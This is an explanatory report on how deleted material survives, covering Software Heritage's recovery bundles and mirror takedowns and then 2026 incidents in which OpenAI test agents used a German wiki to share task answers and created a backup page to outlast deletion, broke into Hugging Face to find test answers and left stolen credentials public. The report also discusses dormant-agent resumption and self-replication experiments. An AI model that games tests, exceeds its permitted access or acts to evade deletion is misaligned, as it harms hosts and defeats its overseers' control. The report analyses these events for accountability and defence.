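Software Heritage's *Recovery bundles* gives three reasons for saving an encrypted copy, called a recovery bundle, before each removal. The program needs the bundle to undo a removal, staff may have made a mistake, and a legal investigation may require the archive to keep the material while withholding it from everyone else.

Each bundle has its own decryption key, which the program divides among several people using Shamir's secret sharing. The simplest version, in which any two people can recover the key, uses a straight line. The key is the point where the line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets a different point on the line. One point gives its holder no information about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Any two people can combine their points to determine the line and find the key. If three people are required,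 the method uses a curve that takes three points to determine, and so on for larger numbers.

Software Heritage divides the key between groups and then within each group. In the example in *Using swh-alter*, opening a bundle requires both the legal team and the system administrators. Either the data protection officer or the chief legal officer can act for the legal team. The administrators need two of their three hardware keys, which are small devices that plug into a computer. No lawyer or administrator could open the bundle alone, and losing one hardware key wouldn't lock everyone out.

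This arrangement is sensible, but the staff instructions undermine it. When the program creates a bundle, it also displays the complete decryption key, which the operator is instructed to save next to the bundle "during the test period". Anyone who can read that folder can then open the bundle without the legal team or the hardware keys. The instructions give no end date for the test, so the protection may be weaker in practice than it was designed to be.

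A bundle can have an optional expiry date, which in a sample record is one year after the removal. The archive still has the material and can restore it until staff delete the bundle. This makes little difference to someone who wants a leaked file out of public view, but if someone wants personal data destroyed, the removal isn't complete while the bundle exists.

### Mirrors in other countries

ENEA, an Italian public research agency, opened the first full mirror of the archive to the public on 13 December 2023, according to Software Heritage. GRNET, which provides network services to Greek universities, runs another. In February, Software Heritage (2026) announced a third mirror in Spain and mentioned a forthcoming one in Germany.

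The mirrors keep up with the archive by subscribing to a stream of new objects. Software Heritage's *Mirror Operations* explains that every addition to the archive produces a message, which the mirror uses to fetch and store the same object. The stream doesn't include deletions, so a file that staff have removed from the archive in France stays on the Italian and Greek mirrors until someone there removes it too.

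Software Heritage's *Ethical Charter for Mirrors* calls for copies under different institutions and in different jurisdictions, so that no single failure can destroy the collection. Mirror operators promise to protect personal data even where local law doesn't require it, and to keep any restrictions Software Heritage has introduced to reduce harm, but they don't promise to repeat its removals.

Mirrors may also give researchers the full dataset, after asking them not to redistribute it. The charter has no procedure for telling those researchers about later removals.

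According to Software Heritage's *Takedown notices on mirrors*, when staff act on a removal request, they email mirror operators the addresses of the affected repositories and the reasons for the removal, such as "copyright violation" or "harmful content". They don't forward the request because it contains private information about the sender. An operator with a public mirror should hide the material "as soon as possible", then review the reasons and decide whether to delete it or make it visible again. Neither step has a fixed deadline.

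Software Heritage wants mirror operators to hide removed material quickly because a list of removals can itself cause harm. If the archive removes a repository containing someone's home address and phone number after a complaint, anyone who knows about the removal could copy the repository from a mirror, perhaps for blackmail. Keeping the list secret wouldn't prevent this for long, since outsiders can compare two of the archive's public data exports to see which repositories are gone. The engineers therefore accept that the list is effectively public and concentrate on getting the mirrors to hide the material first.

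Hiding the repository also gives operators time to decide what to do. A lawyer in Athens, for example, can review the case after a public holiday without leaving the repository open to visitors in the meantime.

Mirror operators, however, have little to base their decision on. The person making the request had to send Inria a detailed legal explanation, but the operators get only the archive's reasons, which may be no more than a few words. An operator can usually tell whether a repository contains someone's phone number by looking at it, but can't tell who owns the copyright in a program that way, and an operator who doubts the archive's decision would have to investigate from scratch.

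### How much of the automatic feed works

The engineers planned to replace the emails with an automatic system. Software Heritage's *Design and implement tools to propagate removal to mirrors* proposes that the main archive publish each removal on a feed, with the reason and the hashes of the deleted objects. Software on the mirrors would add the hashes to a blocklist and stop showing those objects. Each mirror's operator would then review the case, probably on a web page, and either delete the objects or take them off the blocklist.

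Much of this now exists as working code. The program in Software Heritage's *Source code for swh.alter.mirror_notification_watcher* (2024) waits for a notice, hides every object listed in it and emails the mirror's operator. The operator types a command to choose what happens next. One option, which the plan did not include, is to keep the objects in storage but hide them permanently. An operator who chooses deletion also creates a recovery bundle, so the mirror would have its own encrypted copy.

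It is less clear whether the mirrors use the program. The manual for the removal tools requires mirrors to run it, but the takedown notice policy still describes the necessary tools as "not yet available" and has operators rely on email. The program isn't among the services listed in Software Heritage's guide to setting up a mirror. This is weak evidence, because the guide's example uses software from April 2024 and may be older than the program. Mirrors are also free to run different software, but they would then need their own way to read the feed.

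The code exists, but Software Heritage has published nothing showing that the Italian or Greek mirror depends on it. The policy page may be out of date.

The two methods differ most when an operator does nothing. If the notice comes by email, the mirror keeps showing the material until someone acts on the message. The automatic program hides the material immediately and keeps it hidden until someone decides to restore it. An understaffed mirror would therefore leave a harmful repository online if it relied on email, and might hide a legitimate one for months if it used the program. Wrongly hiding a repository is the less serious mistake, because the main archive has already removed it and the operator can restore it with one command.

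The mirror's blocklist catches re-uploads better than the archive's own because it blocks file hashes, while the archive blocks addresses. A file that an operator has permanently hidden on the mirror should stay hidden there even if the archive later collects it from a new address and sends it to the mirror again. The main archive would show the new copy.

### The case for letting mirrors refuse

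Software Heritage defends mirror operators' freedom to decide on removals with the example of youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos. GitHub once took the code down, but Software Heritage says it would not have. A claim that succeeds in one country may have no basis in another. If every mirror deleted material automatically, people everywhere could read only what the strictest law applying to the main archive allowed. A forged or mistaken request that got past the staff in France would also destroy every public copy at once.

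These are good reasons to have someone check before deleting, but the legal argument is stronger in theory than it is today. Italy, Greece, Spain and Germany are all in the European Union, so all four mirrors come under the same data protection regulation as the archive. Their copyright laws differ more, but far less than French law differs from American law. A mirror outside Europe would make the argument much more convincing.

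If a mirror's operator refuses to follow a removal, a person with a legitimate complaint has to apply to that mirror separately and deal with another country's law. They are still better off than someone looking for copies of a GitHub repository in China, because Software Heritage publishes a list of its mirrors and each one has to handle requests sent to it directly. With two mirrors, this means at most two more requests, though the burden would be much heavier with twenty.

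The reason for the removal should also matter. An operator who restores an old open-source program after a doubtful copyright claim is serving an archive's purpose. It is hard to think of a good reason to restore a private person's home address, and the charter's promise to protect personal data already weighs against it. Software Heritage could reasonably require mirrors to follow removals of such personal data and let them decide whether to follow others.

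### An author who wanted the data changed

Names are harder to deal with than leaked files, because every commit records its author. In *Concerns/questions around Software Heritage Archive*, Eure (March 2024) told other Guix developers that the archive had treated a programmer badly after a name change. Eure was also unhappy that people were using the archive to build language models.

The programmer, who blogged as arborelia, had already corrected the name in their own code, updating the documentation and rewriting the repository's history so that every commit had the new name. The archive still had the old commits, so arborelia asked for a correction under European data protection law. They later sent a formal letter demanding that the archive delete their data and notify any organisations it had shared the data with.

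The archive's data protection officer refused, on the grounds that several people had written the software and released it under licences that allow copying, and that the archive's mission was to keep every version intact (quoted in Biscuolo, 2024, *the right to rewrite history to rectify the past*). The officer offered instead to display arborelia's preferred name throughout the archive.

The archive changes displayed names with a table that matches an email address to a new name. The stored commit stays as it was, and the software substitutes the new name whenever someone views the commit. A visitor who asks for the complete Git history may not get it, because commits with a substituted name no longer match their hashes.

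Arborelia rejected the offer, saying "I want them to change the data." Under a display rule, the archive would indefinitely keep a table linking Arborelia's former name to the new one, and they didn't trust the organisation to look after it. They also doubted that the French data protection regulator would act against Inria, another public body.

Biscuolo sided with the archive. He argued that the old name may have been accurate when arborelia published it, and that the law makes exceptions for archiving in the public interest and for historical research. He also asked whether people who had lawfully received a copy of free software would have to rewrite it whenever one of its authors changed their name. Biscuolo advises his own small company on data protection but says he isn't a lawyer.

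His practical objection has some merit, because changing one name in an old commit changes the hash of every later commit, and other people's forks would still contain the originals. But arborelia had already rewritten the history and published the corrected version. The archive could have collected that version and deleted the old one. It already deletes whole repositories for copyright owners, so it can't treat the integrity of its records as absolute. The better argument for refusing was that other people had contributed to the software, though they would have lost little if the corrected version contained all their work.

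Software Heritage's current rules on changes to the archive allow staff, in some cases, to collect an updated repository and remove what they had archived before. They can also permanently restrict access to copies of the same files from other addresses. If the author can't update the main repository, staff can hide some or all of the content and replace the displayed name. The separate content policy still states that the archive can't alter or delete data in a project's history, so someone who reads only that page might not learn that removal is possible.

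Neither approach automatically changes what the mirrors show. If staff delete the old repository, the mirror operators should get a notice and can hide their copies. If staff only substitute the name, they delete nothing, and the removal notice has no field for a new name anyway. The Italian and Greek mirrors will keep showing the old name unless Software Heritage tells their operators some other way and the operators make the same substitution.

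## What OpenAI's agents left on public sites in 2026

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents uploaded the material that outlasted a deletion, whereas people had chosen to upload it in the earlier cases. From May to early July, agents that OpenAI was training or testing posted thousands of messages on public wikis, mostly on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. In July a separate group of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and kept tools and stolen files in public repositories there. Both groups acted outside the limits of their test environments. Moderators and hosts deleted much of what the agents left, but investigators recovered a large part of it.

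### Two public repositories on Hugging Face

The July agents were taking a security test and went to Hugging Face to look for the answers. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes two repositories the agents used for storage. HiddenLayer's monitoring software found the repositories during the incident and listed their files and past commits. The resulting catalogue contained 544 objects, or 547 according to HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of them, more than 93% on either count.

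The objects included the source code of the agents' tools, the output of commands they had run and files they had copied from Hugging Face's internal systems. One file contained 55 configuration records, which HiddenLayer considers detailed enough to guide another attacker. Five other files came from an earlier agent's attempt at a security test and included its strategy notes, a transcript of its session and its error log.

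The agents had also uploaded working passwords and keys to these repositories, where any visitor could read them. A temporary key for Amazon's cloud service expired shortly after midnight on the night of the uploads. A database password would work until someone changed it. HiddenLayer reported the credentials to the affected company and left them out of its publications.

The two repositories show only part of what the agents stored. The uploads spanned less than nine hours on 11 and 12 July, during a campaign of about 108 hours, and HiddenLayer saw signs that the agents were using other repositories at the same time. It also couldn't read many of the files because the agents had encrypted them. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which also refers to datasets that the agents controlled and used for storage. According to the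 timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test.

### When the repositories disappeared

The two repositories were probably gone by 16 July and almost certainly by 31 July, but none of the published accounts gives the exact date. HiddenLayer reports that they stayed public throughout the campaign, which ended on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, lists steps the company had taken, such as closing the security flaw, rebuilding affected machines and replacing credentials, but does not mention deleting the agents' repositories.

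The earlier date depends on a claim by Boyd Kane, who usually researches language model evaluation. Kane wrote that the companies involved in several such attacks had removed all traces from the internet by the time the attacks became public. This is weak evidence for a particular day, because Kane was describing more than one incident and later found surviving traces. HiddenLayer's statement of 31 July that the exposure had ended is stronger evidence.

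The outside review of the incident doesn't settle the question. OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study risks from AI, to examine what the agents had done. Redwood Research says the reviewers focused mainly on 7–13 July and did not cover OpenAI's planned remediation.

### Copies in a malware archive

Hugging Face had also created copies itself by sending every file in the two repositories to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware with many antivirus programs and lets security researchers study them. On 31 July HiddenLayer reported that VirusTotal's subscribers could still get the files. The 34 or 37 objects that HiddenLayer had failed to retrieve may be there too.

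Malware archives are useful partly because they let researchers study an attack after the host has deleted the files. But the scan covered everything in the repositories, so Hugging Face's stolen configuration records and passwords went to VirusTotal along with the agents' tools. Far fewer people can access them there than in a public repository, which reduces the harm, but Hugging Face can't delete these copies itself and would have to ask VirusTotal to withdraw them.

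Most of the stolen files were not malware in the usual sense. A host could therefore scan uploads for harmful programs without letting an outside service keep a copy of every file, though researchers would lose some of the context for an attack.

### Copies elsewhere on Hugging Face

Kane found more of the agents' files in hub-stats, a public collection on Hugging Face that automatically recorded information about uploaded datasets. Its routine updates had copied some of the agents' attack code, which remained there after the original datasets disappeared.

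Kane had used OpenAI's Codex for the search, which took about a day. Kane made the fair criticism that the clean-up had probably been thorough enough to deter a human searcher but not a machine. Few people would spend weeks looking for a file buried in a large statistical collection, but now someone with no experience in computer security can find it by leaving an agent to work overnight.

Some web addresses the agents had used during the attack no longer worked when Kane tried them, and hub-stats was offline by 9 August, so Kane's claim that nothing is ever gone from the internet goes too far. Taking down the whole collection removed the agents' files from it, but also cut off access to its records of everyone else's datasets.

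Researchers who continued Kane's search found stolen data in a public repository that belonged to Hugging Face. The agents had apparently saved the data there using a staff member's stolen credentials. The researchers told the company, and together they removed exposed keys from public repositories. A clean-up that covered only the accounts the agents had created would have missed this repository.

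### Links that stayed public until September

The largest known set of leftovers was outside Hugging Face. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes almost a million links that the agents had created to hold pieces of their programs, mainly on a public link-shortening service. Three people at the start-up Parse came across some of the links in September, after learning that OpenAI agents had tried to use Parse's product in June. Over two weeks they recovered more than 80,000 pieces of attack code.

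They told Hugging Face on 21 September and OpenAI on 24 September, and published their findings with several other researchers the next day. By then, the links had been public for about ten weeks. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched material from its own investigation. It already knew that the agents used link shorteners, but not that this list of links existed.

Hugging Face had therefore studied copies of the code without knowing where all the others were. This did limited damage because Hugging Face had revoked all the affected keys in July, but the links still exposed details of its internal systems.

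Swarm traces released the recovered code after removing credentials, personal information and details of Hugging Face's infrastructure. At Hugging Face's request, it also removed the names of users and repositories. It withheld anything it had not decoded, since nobody could check its contents. It did not name the link service either, so readers can't easily tell whether the service has deleted the links.

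### Deleting 100 pages a day on DseWiki

Wiener Zeitung's *Angriff auf österreichische Website* identifies the operator of DseWiki as Helmut Leitner, an Austrian developer. The site was about 25 years old and had little human activity left. The agents used it mainly to exchange answers to timed research tasks, so later agents had the answers before they did the work.

*Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that published counts of the agents' posts differ in scope. Researchers from the Nightingale collective, who discovered the activity, counted about 18,000 posts across six wikis. Reuters' figure of more than 15,000 edits is for DseWiki alone. The researchers' released data contain 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them from DseWiki. Some news reports wrongly place all 18,000 posts on DseWiki.

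A DseWiki moderator first noticed the posts on 2 June, according to Business Today (2026), and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time. In the busiest period, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The agents created about 4,584 pages in total, compared with the 2,640 that the site's human users had accumulated since 2001.

On 19 June an agent posted a notice that the deletions seemed to be running in alphabetical order. The notice named a backup page whose title began with "ZZZ", which would put it near the end. This could delay the backup's deletion but was a poor way to prevent it, because the page was on the same wiki, the same moderator could delete it, and the public notice showed where it was.

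The agents' edits stopped on 22 June, except for one more burst on 1 and 2 July. ifun.de's *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal* reports that the researchers found visits from OpenAI's network on 21 June and infer that OpenAI stepped in. This is plausible, because the agents had been editing on most days and the moderator had not blocked them. The moderator was still clearing old pages five weeks after the main activity ended.

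Leitner closed the site to open editing on 4 September, the day Reuters published the story. Editing DseWiki now requires a password from him. This prevents new posts of the same kind, but it also ends 25 years of open editing.

### Rebuilding the deleted pages

The Nightingale researchers discovered the activity in late August, about a month after the moderator finished the clean-up. Deleting a page did not erase its earlier versions from the wiki's edit history, so the researchers could still read most of the deleted material and used it to reconstruct the pages.

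The history was incomplete. DseWiki saved every edit of more than 64 characters, and another affected wiki had a threshold of 100. Shorter edits were lost, and a few deleted pages could not be rebuilt. The missing text may have been important, because many of the agents' tasks had a single number as the answer, and a message giving that number could easily be shorter than 64 characters.

Wikis keep old versions so that people can undo mistakes and vandalism. The agents replaced DseWiki's home page with lists of links nine times, and each time someone restored it. The old versions also preserved the agents' messages after the moderator deleted them. Leitner would also have to remove those versions to erase the messages from his site, but until September he and the moderator had little reason to think anyone would search for them.

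The site's server logs, which were also open to the public, showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses, and that OpenAI employees had apparently visited the pages. The agents' messages alone would have been weaker evidence, because anyone can sign a post "OpenAIResearcher".

### Republished copies and further sites

The researchers published their copy of the pages, including the ones they had rebuilt. They removed personal information and left out contributions from the wiki's ordinary users, except for records of the moderator's deletions. A few hours later, Willison had converted the data into a 68 MB database and offered it for download (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*).

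If Leitner erased DseWiki's edit history today, both copies would remain. The researchers couldn't correct copies that people had already downloaded, so they had to get the redaction right before the first release. Leaving out ordinary users altogether was a sensible precaution, since readers don't need their posts to understand what the agents did.

The published data also helped people find other leftovers. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the data to his own AI agent, told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases, and was sharing new sites within hours. By 10 September, a group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most had only a handful of posts, and many finds had no independent confirmation. The original researchers added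 ten sites to their report.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes almost 30 edits that agents made between May and July to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, and more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. At Vanderbilt University, a public page of visitor statistics recorded the web addresses that agents requested. These addresses contained the agents' queries to a crime database and one person's access key, so the university unintentionally published both.

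Small traces like these are hard for an operator to recognise. A teacher who finds a few strange links on a class wiki will probably take them for spam and may leave them there.

### OpenAI's responses

Before the wiki report appeared, OpenAI told Reuters that it couldn't respond meaningfully to findings it had not seen. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that the company also denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation and said the wiki activity was unrelated to the break-in at Hugging Face. The researchers agree that different groups of agents were responsible for the two incidents.

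After publication, OpenAI confirmed that the agents on the wiki were its own but did not comment on the details, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company called the incident misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish a framework within weeks. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when.

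OpenAI's statements were about disclosure, and none of these reports mentions OpenAI helping to remove the posts. If OpenAI employees did visit the wiki on 21 June, the company could have written to the moderator then. It knew which agents it had run and could have searched their records for other sites where they had posted. The moderator could see only one wiki and kept deleting pages by hand until late July.

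OpenAI was more open about the July incident. It published an account on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's, and worked with Hugging Face on the response. But neither company found the list of links that people at Parse found in September.

### Deliberate storage and accidental copies

| Copy | Why it existed | Who could remove it | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two repositories on Hugging Face | Agents stored files there | Hugging Face | Gone by 31 July |
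| Short links | Agents stored code there | The link service | Still public in September |
| Backup page on DseWiki | An agent expected a deletion | The wiki's moderator | Not reported |
| Files at VirusTotal | Hugging Face scanned uploads for malware | VirusTotal | Available to subscribers on 31 July |
| Entries in hub-stats | Software recorded new datasets | The collection's owner or Hugging Face | Offline by 9 August |
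| DseWiki's edit history | Software saved old versions | The wiki's operator | Readable in late August |
| Redacted collections | Researchers published evidence | The publishers, except for downloads | Online in September |

The agents put files in the repositories and links because they needed them during the attack. Little suggests that they wanted this material to last, and *Swarm traces* reports that they tried to delete some evidence of their work. The backup page on DseWiki is the clearest attempt to outlast a deletion. It may not have been the only one, since *Business Today* also mentions messages about preserving communications after shutdowns, but messages about a plan are weaker evidence than a page an agent created.

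The deliberate backup mattered very little, because DseWiki's software was already saving nearly every long edit. Hugging Face's malware scan and hub-stats also made accidental copies, and would have picked up the same files even if the agents had wanted them to disappear within an hour. An investigator who looked only where the agents had chosen to store things would therefore miss some of the best surviving evidence.

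The agents created the links on purpose, but the links probably lasted because nobody who knew what they contained had asked the service to remove them.

### Investigators used the copies, and no agent is known to have resumed from one

In the reported cases, people used the surviving copies for investigations. HiddenLayer examined the files from Hugging Face without running any of them. The Nightingale researchers used the wiki's history to work out what the agents had been doing, and Swarm traces used the links to describe behaviour that neither company had disclosed. The copies were especially valuable because official access was so limited. Nolan quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who compared the outside review of the July incident to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage.

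HiddenLayer points out that anyone watching the repositories during the attack could have collected keys that still worked, but it does not report that anyone did.

None of these accounts describes an agent that stopped and later resumed its work from a surviving copy. The edits on DseWiki on 1 and 2 July came after more than a week of silence, when many of the old pages were still there. Willison notes that these edits were about a different topic, which suggests that new agents were doing a new task rather than earlier agents resuming theirs. He also raises the possibility that the model had learned in training where to find the wiki. If so, agents could have returned to it even if the moderator had deleted every page.

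The earlier agent's notes and transcript are closer to what another agent would need to resume the work. An agent in the July incident copied them from Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for answers that might help it pass the test. HiddenLayer found no sign of an agent using them to continue the earlier agent's work.

The July agents did not consistently use their own files. HiddenLayer found that they had written one tool at least three times instead of reusing it, and had guessed file names that they could have found by listing the directory. They behaved as if they had "no durable memory" of earlier steps, perhaps because their working environments kept resetting or because many agents were working in parallel. Because these agents often failed to build on stored work even while they were running, the incidents are only weak evidence about whether a dormant agent could restart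 from stored files.

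## Whether a dormant agent could resume from a surviving copy

Restarting an agent from stored files is routine when its owner wants to do it. OpenClaw's users, for example, can do it from a backup. It is much less clear whether an agent could resume after its operator had stopped it and a host had deleted its files. All of the following would have to be true:

1. Someone or something copied the agent's state before the host removed it.
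2. At least one copy survived.
3. A person or a running program can find that copy.
4. The files are complete and recent enough to use.
5. A model is available to run them.
6. The agent's credentials still work.
7. Something starts the process.

A surviving copy is the easiest condition to meet, as nearly every earlier case shows. The last condition, that a person or a running program loads the files, is the hardest because stored files do nothing on their own. No dormant agent is publicly known to have resumed from an archive.

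### What would be left of the agent

People and programs often copy files long before anyone asks for their removal. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a malicious imitation of an OpenAI privacy tool that showed more than 200,000 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed it in May. Automated downloads can inflate that count. Few people would choose to download an agent's notes, but monitoring software and archives also collect obscure files.

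Agents can also publish their own state by accident. On 24 November 2026, an unidentified person was using an agent called ARTEX to build malicious models for Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent tested one on its own machine, and the test sent the agent's API key, database password and task list to a Hugging Face repository. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, but the security company JFrog evidently had time to read the leaked data.

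A dormant agent would need only one surviving copy to resume, and that copy could be almost anywhere. Google's cache kept a malicious Go package for three years, and DseWiki's edit history preserved most of the deleted pages.

A stopped agent can't search for its own files, so a person or another program has to find them. Coding agents have made this easier because they can do the searching, as Kane's did. But an old address may lead to the wrong files. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account.

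Surviving files are often incomplete or unreadable. The July agents had encrypted many of the files that HiddenLayer recovered, and DseWiki lost the shortest edits.

Gaps probably matter less for an agent's notes than for ordinary software. A program with a missing file may not run, whereas a language model can read half a task list and guess the rest. Outdated notes are a bigger problem because they may describe a server that has since closed or a task that someone has finished, and an agent that relied on them could waste a lot of effort before it noticed.

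### An agent that depends on a company's model

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their most capable models on their own servers and don't publish the weights. An agent that uses one of these models stops working when the company closes its account, even if copies of its notes survive. The agents in the July incident ran mainly on an unreleased OpenAI prototype, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, so the files they left behind can't be used to restore that model.

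*Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of a TechCrunch report, says that engineers have contained the recent incidents by switching the models off. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026) describes a bipartisan US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, meant to make this easier by requiring AI companies to create a single access point for shutting their AI down.

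A company first has to know which account to close. The ARTEX agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a reseller, so there was another business between OpenAI and the person in charge of the agent. That person could also open a new account if the old one were closed. Opening an account would be much harder for an agent with no human helper, because providers usually ask for a payment method and sometimes for proof of identity.

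### An agent that runs on downloaded weights

No company can switch off a model that people have already downloaded. Two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, spent 293 days studying internet-accessible computers that run such models. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that they found thousands of these computers, including hundreds where someone had removed the model's safeguards. The researchers warned that criminals could take over the computers.

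The surviving files don't have to include the weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could install a working model on another computer. Most of the successful agents copied the weights from the machine they were on, but a few downloaded them from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested it. A dormant agent could therefore resume from a few kilobytes of notes, as long as a suitable model is still on a public hub.

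The task could also resume on a different model. Notes in plain English work with any model that can read them, so a task that began on a company's model could continue on a downloaded one. The new model might be less capable or refuse to do the work. Whether the result would be the same agent is debatable, but that hardly matters to someone trying to stop the task.

Air and colleagues put the price of renting a processor big enough for their smaller models at $1–2 an hour, or roughly $720–1,440 for 30 days. To run the model, someone has to pay this, own the hardware or use someone else's without permission.

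Credentials affect what the agent can do after it starts. An agent on its user's own computer can read its notes and run a downloaded model without passwords, but it can't return to an email account or a rented server if someone has changed the keys. Owners often don't change them, as Truffle Security found when it searched deleted forks.

### Archives and files that people load

Software Heritage stores an agent's notes the same way it stores a licence text, and never runs either. A package registry doesn't run its files either, but developers build them into working programs, which made the cached copy of the fake BoltDB dangerous.

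Model files fall between these two cases. Besides data, a model repository can contain code and settings that affect what happens when a program loads the model. Researchers at the security company Zafran found flaws in Diffusers, a widely used library for image models, that let a repository's code run even when the user had not allowed it. The library's developers fixed the flaws in May. The researchers warned more broadly that model files are "frequently treated as passive data", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026).

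The closest known case of stored files becoming active after a delay is also from Hugging Face. Two of the five malicious models that a researcher found there in November 2026 came from an account called Mir2k. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* reports that the account published them on 14 and 16 November. Both contained a hidden malicious program, but nothing in them would lead anyone to run it until an update on 26 November changed the models' settings.

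黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* instead says that the files were completely clean at first and attracted users before the attacker made them malicious. If so, they contained no dormant malware before the update. HeadTopics is more specific about what the first versions contained, so its account is more likely to be right. In both accounts, the models became dangerous on 26 November.

Even then, chatting with one of the models infected a computer only if the user copied and ran the command at the start of the model's replies. The other three malicious models, from a different account, targeted AI agents that could run commands without asking anyone. 黃 reports that the five models had been downloaded 2,807 times in total by the time Hugging Face removed them, but a download did not necessarily lead to an infection.

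The Mir2k case supports only part of the argument about dormant agents. It shows that harmful material can sit unnoticed on a large hub and become active later. But the attacker was involved throughout, still controlled the account and activated the files by sending the update. A copy archived on 20 November would have stayed inactive, and closing the account before 26 November would have prevented the attack.

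An agent's notes are even less likely to start anything, since ordinary software wouldn't normally load them. But other agents might read them. CovertSwarm describes how OpenAI's test agents picked up notes that earlier runs had left in a shared internal system, and the agents on DseWiki used one another's answers. In both cases, OpenAI had started the later agents for its own purposes, and they came across the notes or answers while working. This may be the most realistic way for an abandoned task to resume unintentionally.

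### Twenty copies, with invented numbers

Suppose an agent's files exist in 20 places and each copy has a 90% chance of being removed. (All the probabilities here are invented.) If the removals are independent, the chance that all 20 copies are removed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one survives is about 88%. If each copy has a 99% chance of being removed, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 18%. To get it below 1%, each removal would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

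Real removals are seldom independent, because one operator often holds several copies. Suppose that four operators hold five copies each, and that each operator deletes either all of its copies or none:

| Who holds the 20 copies | Chance that each copy is removed | Chance that at least one remains |
|---|---|---|
| 20 separate operators | 90% | 88% |
| 20 separate operators | 99% | 18% |
| Four operators with five copies each | 90% | 34% |
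| One operator | 90% | 10% |

With a 90% removal rate, an average of two of the 20 copies remain in every case. Shared operators make complete removal more likely, but they also leave more copies online when removal fails. If a single operator holds all 20 copies and refuses to act, they all stay online.

An average removal rate can also mislead. If operators are certain to delete 19 of 20 copies, but the last is on a private disk that nobody knows about, the average is 95%, but a copy is certain to survive.

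For comparison, removal rates have been measured for Mirai, malware that took over internet-connected devices. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that 92% of infections were gone within 14 days when internet providers quarantined the affected customers, compared with 74% when nobody notified them. Archived files differ from infected devices, but if each of 20 independent copies had a 92% chance of being removed, at least one would still survive about 81% of the time.

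Even if a copy survives, several more conditions must be met before the agent can run again. Suppose that conditions 3 to 6 each have a 50% chance of being met if the earlier ones are, and that there is then a 5% chance that something starts the agent. The chance that the agent resumes is 0.88 × 0.5⁴ × 0.05, or about 0.3%. Raising the chance of removing each copy to 99% would reduce this to about 0.06%. Closing the agent's account with a model provider would reduce it to zero if the agent had no other model to use.

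The agent is much more likely to resume if a person wants to restart it. That person can supply a model, use their own credentials and start the program, so the only remaining requirements are that they find the copy and that its files are usable. With the same invented numbers, the chance rises to 0.88 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 22%, which is 80 times the chance without help.

### Tests of agents that copy themselves

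Researchers have not directly tested whether a dormant agent can return, but they have tested whether a running agent can set up a working copy of a model elsewhere. Air and colleagues, who did most of their work for the research group Palisade, gave each agent one prompt telling it to break into a second computer and install a model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

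| Model controlling the agent | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate excluding refusals | Success rate for all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |

Air and colleagues emphasise the success rates that exclude refusals, which better measure what a model can do. The rates for all runs are closer to what would happen if someone simply asked. Only the Qwen agents could copy themselves. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% between two models released nine months apart, so later models may well do better.

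After a successful run in the experiment, the researchers saved the new machine's entire contents, including the weights and the agent's software. They later loaded the saved state and set the agent to work on another target. Excluding refusals, the agent produced another working copy in 9% of runs at the second stage and 6% at the third. Stored files were therefore enough to restart a working agent, but the researchers had kept those files complete, provided the hardware and started each run themselves.

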